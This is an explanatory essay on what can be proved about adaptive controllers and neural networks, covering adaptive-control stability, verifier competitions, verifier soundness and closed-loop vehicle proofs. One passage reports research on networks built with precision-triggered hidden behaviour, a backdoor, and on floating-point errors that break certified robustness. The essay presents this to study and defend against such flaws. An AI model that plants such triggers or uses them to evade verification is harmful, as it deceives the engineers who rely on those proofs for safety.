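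In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues responded to this problem by computing four "Lyapunov-like" functions while the network was learning. They tested these functions on data from an F-15 fighter simulator. Each run lasted about ten seconds and produced 200 frames. At frame 100 they either jammed the left stabilator, a movable surface on the tail, at three degrees or removed half of the right aileron, a control surface on the wing. The functions spiked at the moment of failure. They fell back close to zero within about 50 frames, or two and a half seconds, after the stabilator jammed, but took longer after the aileron damage.

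A true Lyapunov function never rises, so it can't spike. The spikes are useful evidence that the network no longer fits its data, but they also show that these functions don't prove stability across a failure. Liu and colleagues say that confidence in the network's output drops drastically until the values come down again, and a pilot might most want a guarantee during those seconds. Low values show only that the network has learned the new data, not that the aircraft is safe to fly with what it learned. The case study covered two kinds of damage and one of the controller's five networks.

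### What Rice's theorem rules out

An adaptive system might rewrite its own program instead of adjusting numbers. Its engineers might then want a checker that accepts a proposed program only if it is safe. Rice's theorem limits what any such checker can do. It applies to any property of what programs compute, rather than how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. The theorem states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. This is why no general-purpose program analysis is both sound and complete.

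No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it ever outputs a number above 10, because that algorithm would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Suppose we had such a checker. Given any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q, discards its output, and then outputs 11. The new program outputs a number above 10 if and only if Q stops, so we could find out whether Q stops by running the checker on the new program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs, so the checker can't exist.

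For an adaptive system that may install any program, this means that no checker can accept every safe update and reject every unsafe one. It is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe, or to build a sound checker that rejects every unsafe update along with some safe ones. The theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so an exhaustive search would eventually determine whether an update is safe, but there are far too many states for this to be practical.

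The usual reply to pessimism based on Rice's theorem is that engineers can choose to build programs they are able to prove things about. The projected gain is a good example. No algorithm can decide for every learning program whether it will ever propose a gain above 2, but safety can be proved without knowing this because the projection makes the output safe either way.

I think the reply works for properties that a simple component can enforce, such as a limit on an output. It helps much less with a property like "recognises every pedestrian", because nobody knows how to build a component that enforces it.

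### Stability proofs in adaptive control

The proof about the gain assumed a range for the measurements. In a real controller, the output moves the aircraft or motor, which changes the next measurement and therefore the next update. Control theorists have proofs that cover this whole loop. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, date the major stability result for adaptive control of linear systems to 1980.

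The simplest version has a single measured quantity x, which could be the rate at which an aircraft rolls. Control engineers call the thing under control the plant. Suppose the plant obeys

dx/dt = ax + u

where u is the control input and a is a constant that the engineers don't know. If a is positive, the roll rate grows by itself unless the controller acts. The engineers want the aircraft to behave like a reference model,

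dxₘ/dt = −xₘ + r

where r is the pilot's command. They use the controller u = −kx + r, with an adjustable gain k. If they knew a, they would set k to k* = a + 1, and the plant would obey the same equation as the model. As they don't, the controller has to adjust k during flight.

Let e = x − xₘ be the tracking error and g = k − k* the error in the gain. Subtracting the model's equation from the plant's gives

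de/dt = −e − gx

The tracking error would die away if it weren't for the term gx, which comes from the wrong gain. Now take as a Lyapunov function the sum

V = e²/2 + g²/(2γ)

where γ is a positive number that sets the speed of adaptation. Since k* is constant, g changes at the same rate as k, and the rate of change of V is

dV/dt = −e² − egx + (g/γ)(dk/dt)

The middle term could have either sign, which is a problem because V must never rise. But the engineers are free to choose how k changes. If they choose dk/dt = γex, the last term becomes egx and cancels the middle one, leaving

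dV/dt = −e²

This is never positive, so V never increases. The adaptation rule uses only e and x, which the controller can measure, and not the unknown a.

The bound on V serves the same purpose here as the interval from 0 to 2 did for the simple gain, because if V is at most 2 at the start, it is at most 2 forever. Suppose the engineers know only that a lies between −1 and 1, so k* lies between 0 and 2, and they start with k = 0, no tracking error and γ = 1. Then V starts at 2 or less, so the tracking error never exceeds 2 and the gain never differs from its ideal value by more than 2. If the command r is bounded, the tracking error also goes to zero. V can't fall below zero, so the total of e² over time is finite, and e can't change quickly enough to keep making brief excursions from zero.

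The proof guarantees good tracking, but it does not guarantee that the gain reaches k*. If the pilot gives no command and the aircraft isn't rolling, e and x are both zero, so the controller has no information with which to correct the gain.

This claim about a continuously adapting system is provable for every value of a in the range and every bounded command. The proof requires that a never changes, that the input acts immediately and with known strength, that the sensor is exact, and that nothing else affects x.

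### Rohrs's counterexample

In the early 1980s Charles Rohrs, then a doctoral student at MIT, investigated what happens when such assumptions are slightly wrong. The published stability proofs covered more complicated plants than the one above. According to *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985), they all required the designer to know the plant's relative degree and an upper limit on the order of its equation. The relative degree is the number of times one has to differentiate the output before the input appears in the equation, which is one for the plant above.

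No designer knows these things about a physical machine. Actuators lag and structures flex, and engineers leave the fastest of these effects out of their models, partly to keep the controller simple. To test what this omission can do, Rohrs and colleagues simulated a plant that was first-order like the one above, except for two extra modes that the controller's designer had ignored. These modes were well damped and died away about fifteen times as fast as the part in the model, so an engineer would ordinarily consider them harmless.

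We can see one way the controller fails by adding a constant sensor error d to the simple plant. The controller now measures y = x + d. Suppose the pilot gives no command, so the reference model rests at zero and the measured tracking error is also y. The adaptation rule becomes

dk/dt = γy²

A square is never negative, so the gain can only rise. A higher gain makes y smaller, but as long as a isn't zero, no finite gain makes y zero, and k drifts upwards without limit. This does no harm in the simple plant, where every gain above a is stable. But the plant that Rohrs's group simulated has extra modes, and a standard stability calculation on their equations shows that a fixed feedback gain has to stay below about 17. A gain that keeps drifting upwards will eventually exceed that limit.

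In the simulation with a constant disturbance, the output settled with a small error and stayed settled for a long time while the gain crept up, and then the system became unstable. The same drift occurred with a sinusoidal disturbance at every frequency the group tried. Making the disturbance smaller only postponed the failure. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of whatever part of the disturbance remains in the output, so a disturbance a tenth as large takes a hundred times as long to cause instability. A test could easily end before the failure, and an engineer who watched only the output would see a controller that had settled.

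The controller can also fail because of the pilot's commands. At a frequency of 16.1 radians per second, the output of the simulated plant lags half a cycle behind the input, so a correction pushes in the wrong direction. The adaptation multiplies the error by a measured signal, integrates the result over time and multiplies by the signal again. If the error and the measured signal oscillate at the same frequency, the correction gets steadily stronger. A command oscillating at 16.1 radians per second made the system unstable, while a slightly larger oscillation at 8 radians per second didn't.

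In the unstable run, the gains were still well inside the range that would have been stable if they had stayed fixed. The system became unstable because the gains were changing. This is the same problem as with the two modes, in a more realistic setting.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that designers could not use the published algorithms with confidence on practical plants. They recommended switching to a known stable backup controller, or a similar safeguard, wherever disturbances might set off the instability. The stability theorems remained true for plants that met their assumptions, but they argued that real plants do not meet those assumptions.

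Karl Johan Åström, a leading figure in adaptive control, wrote a commentary that the journal printed directly after the paper. He accepted the simulations but explained the failure differently, as the result of learning from uninformative signals. A constant command contains enough information to determine only one parameter, and the controller was adjusting two. Many pairs of values therefore fit the data equally well, and disturbances could push the parameters along the whole line of such pairs until they became too large. Åström's advice was "don't fit a model to bad data". He proposed making sure that the command varies enough, at frequencies low enough to avoid the ignored modes, and stopping adaptation when it doesn't.

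The two explanations are compatible. Rohrs's group had already conceded that varied commands can help, but cautioned that the system may then tolerate only an extremely small modelling error. A proof that relies on Åström's remedy must also assume that the commands vary, and a pilot on a long straight flight won't vary them. The controller would have to add small test movements of its own or, as Åström suggested, turn the adaptation off. Rohrs, Stein and Åström later wrote *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (1985) together.

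### Proofs that allow for disturbances

Researchers answered the counterexample by changing the adaptation rule. One change, often called leakage, adds a term that continually pulls the parameters back towards zero. In the simple plant, the rule becomes

dk/dt = γex − σk

with a small positive σ. When the gain drifts upwards, the pull gets stronger until it balances the drift. Matsutani and colleagues describe how this restores a proof for bounded disturbances. V may now rise when the errors are small, but it must fall whenever they are large, so it can't grow forever.

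The engineers can now prove only the weaker claim that the errors stay bounded, not that the tracking error goes to zero, because the leakage keeps pulling the gain away from its ideal value even when there is no disturbance. They accept some loss of accuracy in the undisturbed case to get a guarantee that still holds when there are disturbances.

Leakage still does not account for the modes that the designer ignored. An outside disturbance, such as a gust, may have a known maximum, but the effect of an ignored mode depends on the control input, which depends on the state of the aircraft. Engineers therefore cannot assume in advance that this effect is bounded, since that is part of what they are trying to prove.

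Matsutani and colleagues deal with this by projection, the same device that rescued the gain example, in a smoother form. They first prove that the parameters stay within a chosen limit however large the tracking error becomes. Once that is settled, they can treat the adaptive system as a linear one whose coefficients vary within known bounds, and use a Lyapunov function that also includes the state of the ignored modes. The result is that everything stays bounded from any starting state of the plant, provided that

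4 βₘ βη θₘₐₓ λₘₐₓ < 1

Here θₘₐₓ is the limit on the size of the adjustable parameters and λₘₐₓ is the largest factor by which the plant might amplify the control input. The two β terms measure how strongly the input drives the reference model and the ignored modes, relative to how fast each dies away. An ignored mode that is weak or dies away fast has a small βη and is easier to tolerate.

Under this condition, if the engineers double the range over which the parameters may move, they halve the βη that the proof allows. They also have to know a limit on βη, which describes the part of the machine that they left out of the model. They can estimate this limit by shaking the real aircraft and measuring its response, but then the proof depends on the quality of those measurements.

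The theorem also requires that the plant is linear and does not change over time, that the controller can measure every state in the model, and that the ideal parameters lie within the projection limit. If a wing breaks off in flight, at least one of these conditions is violated at that moment, though the theorem may apply again afterwards if the damaged aircraft meets them all.

Delays are harder to handle, and every digital controller responds a little late. Matsutani and colleagues extend their result to late inputs by replacing the delay with a mathematical approximation that is accurate over a limited range of frequencies. They say the resulting condition essentially requires the plant to be stable without any control. This excludes the aircraft with positive a, for which the controller is most needed. The theorem applies to the approximation, so engineers still have to argue that the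 real delay behaves enough like it.

Even so, adaptive control is the most favourable case for provable claims about systems that adapt. The proofs cover infinitely many configurations and the movement among them. When a counterexample exposed an unrealistic assumption, researchers could identify it and replace it with a milder one, because the adaptation rule was a short equation that they had chosen themselves. Doing the same for a neural network with thousands of weights is much harder.

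### The X-15 accident

Discussions of adaptive control often mention the loss of an X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, on 15 November 1967. The accident killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. The aircraft had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), a review for NASA, describes the loss as the only fatal flight accident in aerospace to involve a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

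The controller was one of several things that went wrong. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, trace the loss to failures in the electrical power, flight control system and instruments, which affected both the aircraft's motion and the pilot's decisions. They also blame oversights in the design of the cockpit interface. Adams reported a spin at 10:34:01. The MH-96 controller began to oscillate 36 seconds later, when the aircraft had already come out of the spin. The oscillation therefore can't have caused the spin, although it may have ended the chance of recovery.

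The accident happened more than a decade before the stability results of 1980, so it was not a failure of any such proof, although it is sometimes taken as a warning about proofs. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later reproduced the controller's behaviour in a detailed simulation of the aircraft and the MH-96. They then used the stability theory developed since the accident to design a replacement that they call provably correct. As with the other proofs, whether theirs holds in flight depends on how closely the equations match the real aircraft.

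## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

Unlike an adaptive controller, a frozen network is a fixed function, so a proof about it doesn't need to cover later updates. Most networks repeat two operations, layer after layer. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then applies a function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

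A verifier for a trained neural network takes a set of permitted inputs and a property of the outputs. It may prove that the property holds for all of those inputs, find a counterexample, or run out of time.

### Bounds on a small network

Consider a network with one input and two ReLU units:

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x)

The input x lies between 0 and 1, and the property to prove is y ≤ 0.6. The property is true because y is the distance between x and 0.5, which is never more than 0.5. A verifier has to prove this from the weights.

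The method that takes the least computation is to push intervals through the network. Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 0.5. The second unit's output has the same bounds, so y lies between 0 and 1. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the property. The first unit reaches 0.5 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = 0, but the method bounds each unit separately, without using the fact that both depend on the same x.

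Splitting the inputs at x = 0.5 solves the problem. On the left half, the first unit outputs zero and the second at most 0.5, so y ≤ 0.5. On the right half, the second unit outputs zero and the first at most 0.5, so the same bound holds. Branch and bound does this systematically. It computes bounds for a region, stops if they prove the property, and otherwise divides the region and tries each part.

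A verifier can also use tighter bounds. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x − 0.5) never exceeds the line 0.5x, and ReLU(0.5 − x) never exceeds the line 0.5(1 − x). Adding the two lines gives y ≤ 0.5 without splitting. Linear bounds work better than intervals here because they preserve how each unit's output depends on x. They still leave some slack. At x = 0.5, for example, the first line is at 0.25 but the unit outputs zero. In a deep network the slack builds up from layer to layer, so verifiers usually combine linear bounds with splitting.

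All of these are forms of reachability analysis, because each computes a set that contains every output the network can produce. If the set lies inside the permitted range, the property holds. If it doesn't, the network may still be safe.

### Exact methods and their cost

A constraint solver checks the same property by searching for a counterexample, here an x between 0 and 1 with y > 0.6. If x is at least 0.5, then y = x − 0.5, so y > 0.6 requires x > 1.1. If x is less than 0.5, then y = 0.5 − x, so y > 0.6 requires x < −0.1. Both are outside the permitted range, so there is no counterexample and the property holds.

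Mixed-integer programming expresses the two cases with a switch s that must be 0 or 1. Write z for x − 0.5 and h for the first unit's output. The constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 0.5s, h ≤ z + 0.5(1 − s)

The constraints force h to equal z when the switch s is 1 and to be zero when s is 0, which is how a ReLU behaves. Once the switches have values, every constraint is linear, and standard optimisation software can search for the largest possible y, which is 0.5 for this network.

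Given exact arithmetic and enough time, these methods are sound and complete for ReLU networks, but the time needed can be enormous. Each unit can be on or off, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid checking most of these by using bounds to show that many units stay on, or stay off, throughout the region.

Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means, roughly, that it is as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Szász and colleagues give this as a main disadvantage of exact methods. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a set of test networks that helps to explain why the problem is so hard. Each network encodes a logical formula, and its inputs stand for variables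 that are false at 0 and true at 1. One half of the network computes whether the formula is true. The other half rules out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. An expression such as x − ReLU(2x − 1) can do this because it is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every formula of this kind, and nobody has found such a method.

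This result concerns the worst case, and many networks are much easier, including those in the best-known benchmark. It consists of 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units, five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. In 2017, Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, which make 186 problems. Early verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

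### The 2026 competition

The ACAS Xu results come from an annual competition in which the organisers run every verifier on cloud computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools and 24 benchmarks.

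The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines linear bounds, computed on graphics processors, with branch and bound, and also uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | What the property covers | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved or wrong |
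|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of aircraft states | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small changes to an image | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small changes to an image | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | Small changes to an image | 139 | 38 | 23 |
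| VGG-16 | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 94% depends on which problems were chosen, so it can't be read as a success rate for neural networks in general. Almost a third of the problems concern the sentence classifiers, which are tiny, and the people who propose a benchmark also decide how hard to make it. For the vision transformers, the proposers removed every image that a simple method could already verify. For VGG-16, some properties let only a single pixel vary. This helps explain how the winner could solve every problem on VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 62% on the vision transformers, which are about two thousand times smaller. Network design also matters, since transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than ReLU networks do.

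Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues argue in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that the networks researchers verify are not the ones people use, and compare the competition's networks with language models of hundreds of billions of parameters. This objection still applies to the 2026 results, because even the largest network in the table is about a thousand times smaller than such a model and has a much simpler design.

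### Wrong answers from verifiers

In the competition, a tool that reports that a property holds does not have to show its proof. It gets the points unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The organisers score this way because they usually don't know the right answer in advance, but a wrong proof can therefore go unnoticed.

The main track had 1,135 incorrect results. Agate, an early version of a new tool, produced 955 of them, and its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and the winner had one. These counts are a poor measure of unsoundness because they include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. False proofs are more serious because they could lead engineers to deploy an unsafe network.

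The tool SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values and reports that a property holds if they stay within the limits. Its developer describes these reports as "high-confidence but unsound", since a violation could lie between the samples. The competition still counted 204 of them as correct. This is reasonable for a contest scored on right answers, but an engineer can't use these results to support a provable claim.

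The results on the vision transformers also call for caution. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems and received no penalty, though the next best tool managed only 123. The benchmark contains few if any properties with known counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's results may be right, but its score is weak evidence for them. In 2023, a tool called Marabou also reported 100% on a vision transformer benchmark. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that those results were unsound because of problems with an external solver.

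Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark to catch such errors. They trained 26 networks to misclassify particular inputs chosen in advance, while also training them so that the usual searches for counterexamples would fail. A verifier that tries a quick search first will therefore probably find nothing and then attempt a proof. If it reports that the property holds, it is wrong, because the researchers already know a counterexample. They also included ordinary problems so that developers couldn't assume every property was false. Using 206 hidden counterexamples, they found bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

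The 2026 competition included a version of this benchmark, the only one on which α,β-CROWN received a penalty. NeuralSAT received eight there. The developers of the runner-up, Vibecheck, wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It received no penalties on any benchmark, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the verifier is sound.

### Does the proof hold for the deployed network?

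Even a correct proof may not cover the deployed network, because computers round the results of arithmetic. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that rounding can produce real counterexamples to properties that a verifier has certified.

In "Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error", Jia and Rinard took images that a complete verifier, MIPVerify, had reported as robust, meaning that no change within a small set limit would alter the image's classification. They dimmed each image until the verifier only just reported it as robust, and found the change within that limit that brought it closest to misclassification. Then they added random changes of up to 0.0000002 to the pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, to try to change the label. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations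 of the network, and the label changed in 82 of the 320 cases. Of those 82, 32 involved a fast method of computing convolutions that has larger rounding errors than the other methods.

These counterexamples are all very close to the boundary between two classes, so an ordinary user would rarely encounter one. Verifying changes of up to 0.1 but claiming robustness only up to 0.09999 leaves a margin for rounding error, but a margin supports a provable claim only if someone has also proved a limit on that error. Jia and Rinard reject the use of a margin because the error can be much larger in some networks, and an attacker who designs the network can make it as large as they like.

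Szász and colleagues developed a working method for an attacker to make a network's behaviour depend on numerical precision. In single precision, computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because the computer can't represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it down to 2²⁴. In double precision, the result is 1. A unit that computes this sum can therefore detect the precision and switch on hidden behaviour. One network with such a unit classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other.

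The outputs of other networks in the study changed with the order of additions, which can depend on the hardware, the software and the number of images processed together. With the same software on a graphics processor, one network scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. Verifying the network in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the deployed network doesn't compute that way.

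A company that trains its own network has less to fear from deliberate sabotage, but it still has to show that what it proved about the verified network holds for the one it runs. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the deployed output if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the deployed network, and these never vary. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the possible values are far enough apart, rounding to the nearest one eliminates the numerical error. Both methods limit how engineers can run the network, and often slow it down.

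The competition organisers faced the same problem, and now run each proposed counterexample on a fixed version of one program. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample does not overturn another tool's proof. Two tools can therefore give opposite answers to the same test problem and both receive points.

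### Proofs that another program can check

Engineers do not have to trust a verifier if it produces a proof that a simpler program can check. This is useful because, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), mature verifiers are so complex that verifying their code would be nearly infeasible. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) also argues for checkers on these grounds and adds that a checker must be more reliable than the verifier.

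Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but showing that none exists is harder. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how Marabou does this with a tree that records each split the verifier made. Every branch ends in contradictory linear constraints, and the proof includes the arithmetic that shows the contradiction. For the small network above, the branch with x ≥ 0.5 contains the constraints y = x − 0.5, x ≤ 1 and y > 0.6. The first two imply y ≤ 0.5, and combining this with the third gives 0.6 < 0.5, which is false. The checker only has to multiply, add and make sure that the branches cover every case. If the verifier made a numerical error, the check fails and the user gets a warning.

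Marabou's original checker was a C++ program, so users still had to trust its code and its rounding. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, wrote a replacement in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. They used the prover to establish formal guarantees about the checker, including the mathematical results behind it. An earlier account, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), explains that the checker uses arithmetic of unlimited precision. This slows the checker down, so it also has modes that use faster data structures or accept parts of a proof without checking them. With the second option, users must trust the verifier for those parts.

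Proofs can also be very large, because a proof tree may need exponentially many branches. One way to reduce their size is to verify a simplified network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a proof in two parts. The first shows that the simplified network has the property. The second shows that its outputs include every output the original network can produce, which is needed to extend the result to the original. The paper describes this as work in progress.

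Checkable proofs are the best answer so far to bugs in verifiers, but few tools produce them. The competition organisers aim to require them in the longer term. Such proofs do not solve the rounding problem, because a checker that uses exact arithmetic confirms a claim about a network that does not round.

### Reusing a proof after retraining

Dolcetti and colleagues describe verification as a one-time cost that developers have to pay again only if the model changes. For an adaptive system, that is a large exception. Suppose retraining raises the weight on the first unit in the small network from 1 to 1.4:

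y = 1.4 ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x)

At x = 1, y is now 0.7, so the property y ≤ 0.6 no longer holds. The old proof was correct, but it applied only to the network before it changed.

If the weight had risen only to 1.1, the property would have remained true, and the verifier could have saved some work by starting with the split at x = 0.5. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) develops this idea. The verifier keeps the tree of splits from the old network, adjusts it according to which splits were useful, and starts from there. A tree that divides each region in two and ends in 1,000 regions has 999 earlier regions where the bounds were too loose. Starting with the final regions avoids recomputing bounds for those 999, which saves about half the work if the old splits still suffice. If they don't, the verifier must split further, and it may find that the property no longer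 holds.

Verifiers can also store conflicts, which are combinations of unit states that they have shown to be impossible. In the small network, the two units can't both have a positive output, because x would have to be above and below 0.5 at once. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that stores conflicts and uses them to skip branches in related problems. Changing the output weights doesn't affect the conflict in the small network. But if retraining changed the first unit to ReLU(x − 0.4), both units would be positive between 0.4 and 0.5, and a verifier that reused the conflict would be unsound. After retraining, the verifier would need to check which stored conflicts still hold.

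These methods reduce the computation needed for a new proof, but the network has no valid proof until the verifier finishes. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes a way to prove a property for many possible updates in advance. The method replaces each weight with an interval and computes bounds that hold for any weights in those intervals. In the small network, suppose the first output weight w can be anything from 0 to 1.2. On the right half, y is at most 0.5w, and so at most 0.6. On the left half, y is at most 0.5 whatever w is. One proof therefore shows that y is at most 0.6 for every network in this range.

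The property can hold for systems that learn during operation as well as for frozen networks. If the learner projects w onto the interval from 0 to 1.2, as the simple controller did with its gain, the property still holds after any number of updates.

Making the intervals wide enough to be useful is difficult. Wider intervals allow larger updates but give looser bounds, and this looseness compounds with each layer. In a chain of ten layers, each with a single positive weight that may rise by 5%, the output can rise by 63%. With 50 layers, it can become more than eleven times as large. A network that must learn something substantially new, such as how a damaged aircraft responds, may well need weights outside any interval for which engineers can prove the property.

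### Local robustness and behaviour in use

Most of the image benchmarks test local robustness. The verifier starts with one image from a test set and tries to prove that the network gives the right label to every image that differs from it by at most a small amount in each pixel. Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs, but only ones very close to the original image. A new photograph of the same object will almost certainly differ by more than the permitted amount in some pixels, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

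The changes that a proof covers are often very small. In one competition benchmark for indoor robots, the example given for camera movement is 0.01 millimetres. The winner solved 99 of the benchmark's 100 problems. A robot that drives across a room soon leaves the region that any such proof covers.

Researchers often summarise robustness by the share of test images for which they have a proof. One image classifier in the 2026 competition labelled 83.54% of 10,000 test images correctly, and the verifier proved that 66.04% of the images would keep the correct label if every pixel changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. These proofs cover only the test images, so for new images the 66% is a statistical estimate. If new images come from the same source as the test images, then with 95% confidence between about 65% and 67% of them would keep the correct label under the same changes.

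If there were time, an engineer could run the verifier on each new image as it arrives. Because the correct label of a new image is unknown, the verifier could show only that similar images get the same label, which would be true even if the network consistently mistook a certain lorry for open sky.

The sentence classifiers have a related problem. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the small network then classifies. The property covers a box of such lists that contains several rewordings of one sentence. A proof for the whole box covers those rewordings, but others may fall outside the box. A counterexample inside the box may be a list that no sentence produces.

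Some benchmarks cover all the inputs that matter. One, cersyve, tests whether safety conditions for a control task hold for every state in a bounded range, and three tools solved all 12 of its problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples. Its networks have between two and six inputs, such as a position or a speed, so engineers can specify the whole range of states and which of them are unsafe. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and nobody can specify which combinations of them show a pedestrian, so a faster verifier would not help.

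## What can be proved about a whole system that contains a learned component?

A proof about a network covers the commands it can give, but whether a command is safe depends on the vehicle that carries it out. Suppose a proof shows that a car's network always orders full braking when its input says a stop sign is less than 43 metres away. The car can still run the sign because the road is wet, or because the camera system overestimated the distance. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) points out that the safety of a network does not immediately imply the safety of the system around it. Engineers need a proof about the closed loop, in which each command changes the vehicle's state and therefore the network's next input.

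### Three assumptions behind proofs about vehicles

Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, identify three assumptions that such proofs usually make:

1. the system already has a symbolic description of the world, such as the positions of all relevant obstacles within some error;
2. the designer has a complete model of what every agent might do, including other drivers;
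3. the designer has a model of motion that predicts accurately enough how each action changes positions and speeds.

Their example is a car at position x, moving at speed v towards a stop sign at m. The car can brake at a rate b or accelerate at a rate A, and it chooses again at least every ε seconds. Engineers can prove that it never passes the sign if it starts with enough room to stop and accelerates only when

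2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

This leaves room to accelerate for ε seconds and then stop. At 20 metres per second, with b = 5, A = 2 and ε = 0.1, the car may accelerate only if the sign is at least 42.8 metres away. If it accelerates from that distance, a tenth of a second later it is moving at 20.2 metres per second with 40.8 metres left, which is exactly its stopping distance.

If a wet road reduces the braking rate to 4 metres per second squared, the same car needs 51 metres and stops about 10 metres past the sign. This violates the assumption about motion, which is part of what engineers must justify when they link the model to the running system. Another car, unlike a stop sign, can move, so a proof about following one also needs an environment assumption that limits how hard it can brake.

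The assumption of a symbolic description affects two of the six conditions. The property includes m, so it is precise only because someone has already turned the scene into positions. While driving, the car has only pixels, and if its vision system places the sign five metres too far away, the car can stop five metres late. None of the three assumptions covers preservation under adaptation, but Fulton and colleagues propose that a system should check its model as it runs and, when the model is wrong, build a new one with new control logic that it can prove correct. They tested part of this idea on a video game and describe the experiments as exploratory.

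### Following the loop step by step

A simpler vehicle shows how a closed-loop proof works and why it is difficult. An aircraft taxis along a runway, x metres to one side of the centre line. Once a second, a network estimates x, and the aircraft steers back towards the line by half the estimate. It starts within 1 metre of the line and must stay within 5 metres. For now, we assume the estimate is exact.

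Closed-loop reachability analysis repeats the same calculation for each second:

1. take the set of states the aircraft could be in, here x from −1 to 1;
2. compute every command the network could give for those states, here corrections from −0.5 to 0.5;
3. apply the physics to get a set that contains every possible next state.

The next offset is x plus the correction, so adding the two intervals gives −1.5 to 1.5. Every further second multiplies the bound by 1.5, and after four seconds it is just over 5 metres, so the proof fails. The actual offset halves every second, so after four seconds it is at most about 6 centimetres. The bound is too large because the calculation treats position and command as independent, which allows an aircraft on the right of the line to steer further right. Intervals caused the same problem inside a single network, but here the error also grows with time.

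*Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) describes tools that track how the command depends on the state. One uses star sets, which can express the state and the command in terms of the same variables, and this removes the error in the taxiing example. With a ReLU network, however, the number of sets can grow very rapidly, and the tool then has to enclose them all in a looser box.

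Another tool, Verisig, treats the network as if it were part of the physics. It works on units that apply a smooth function such as σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Let g(t) = σ(tx). Then g starts at ½ when t = 0, reaches σ(x) when t = 1, and obeys

dg/dt = xg(1 − g)

Software that solves equations of motion can therefore compute a neuron's output by solving this equation over one unit of artificial time. Verisig does this layer by layer, then feeds the resulting command into the vehicle's equations.

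Verifying behaviour over a long journey still takes a lot of computation. Landers and Doryab explain that verifying t decisions by a network with n units is like verifying one network with t × n units. If one of the 300-unit collision-avoidance networks ran ten times a second, verifying seven seconds of its decisions would be like verifying a network with 21,000 units.

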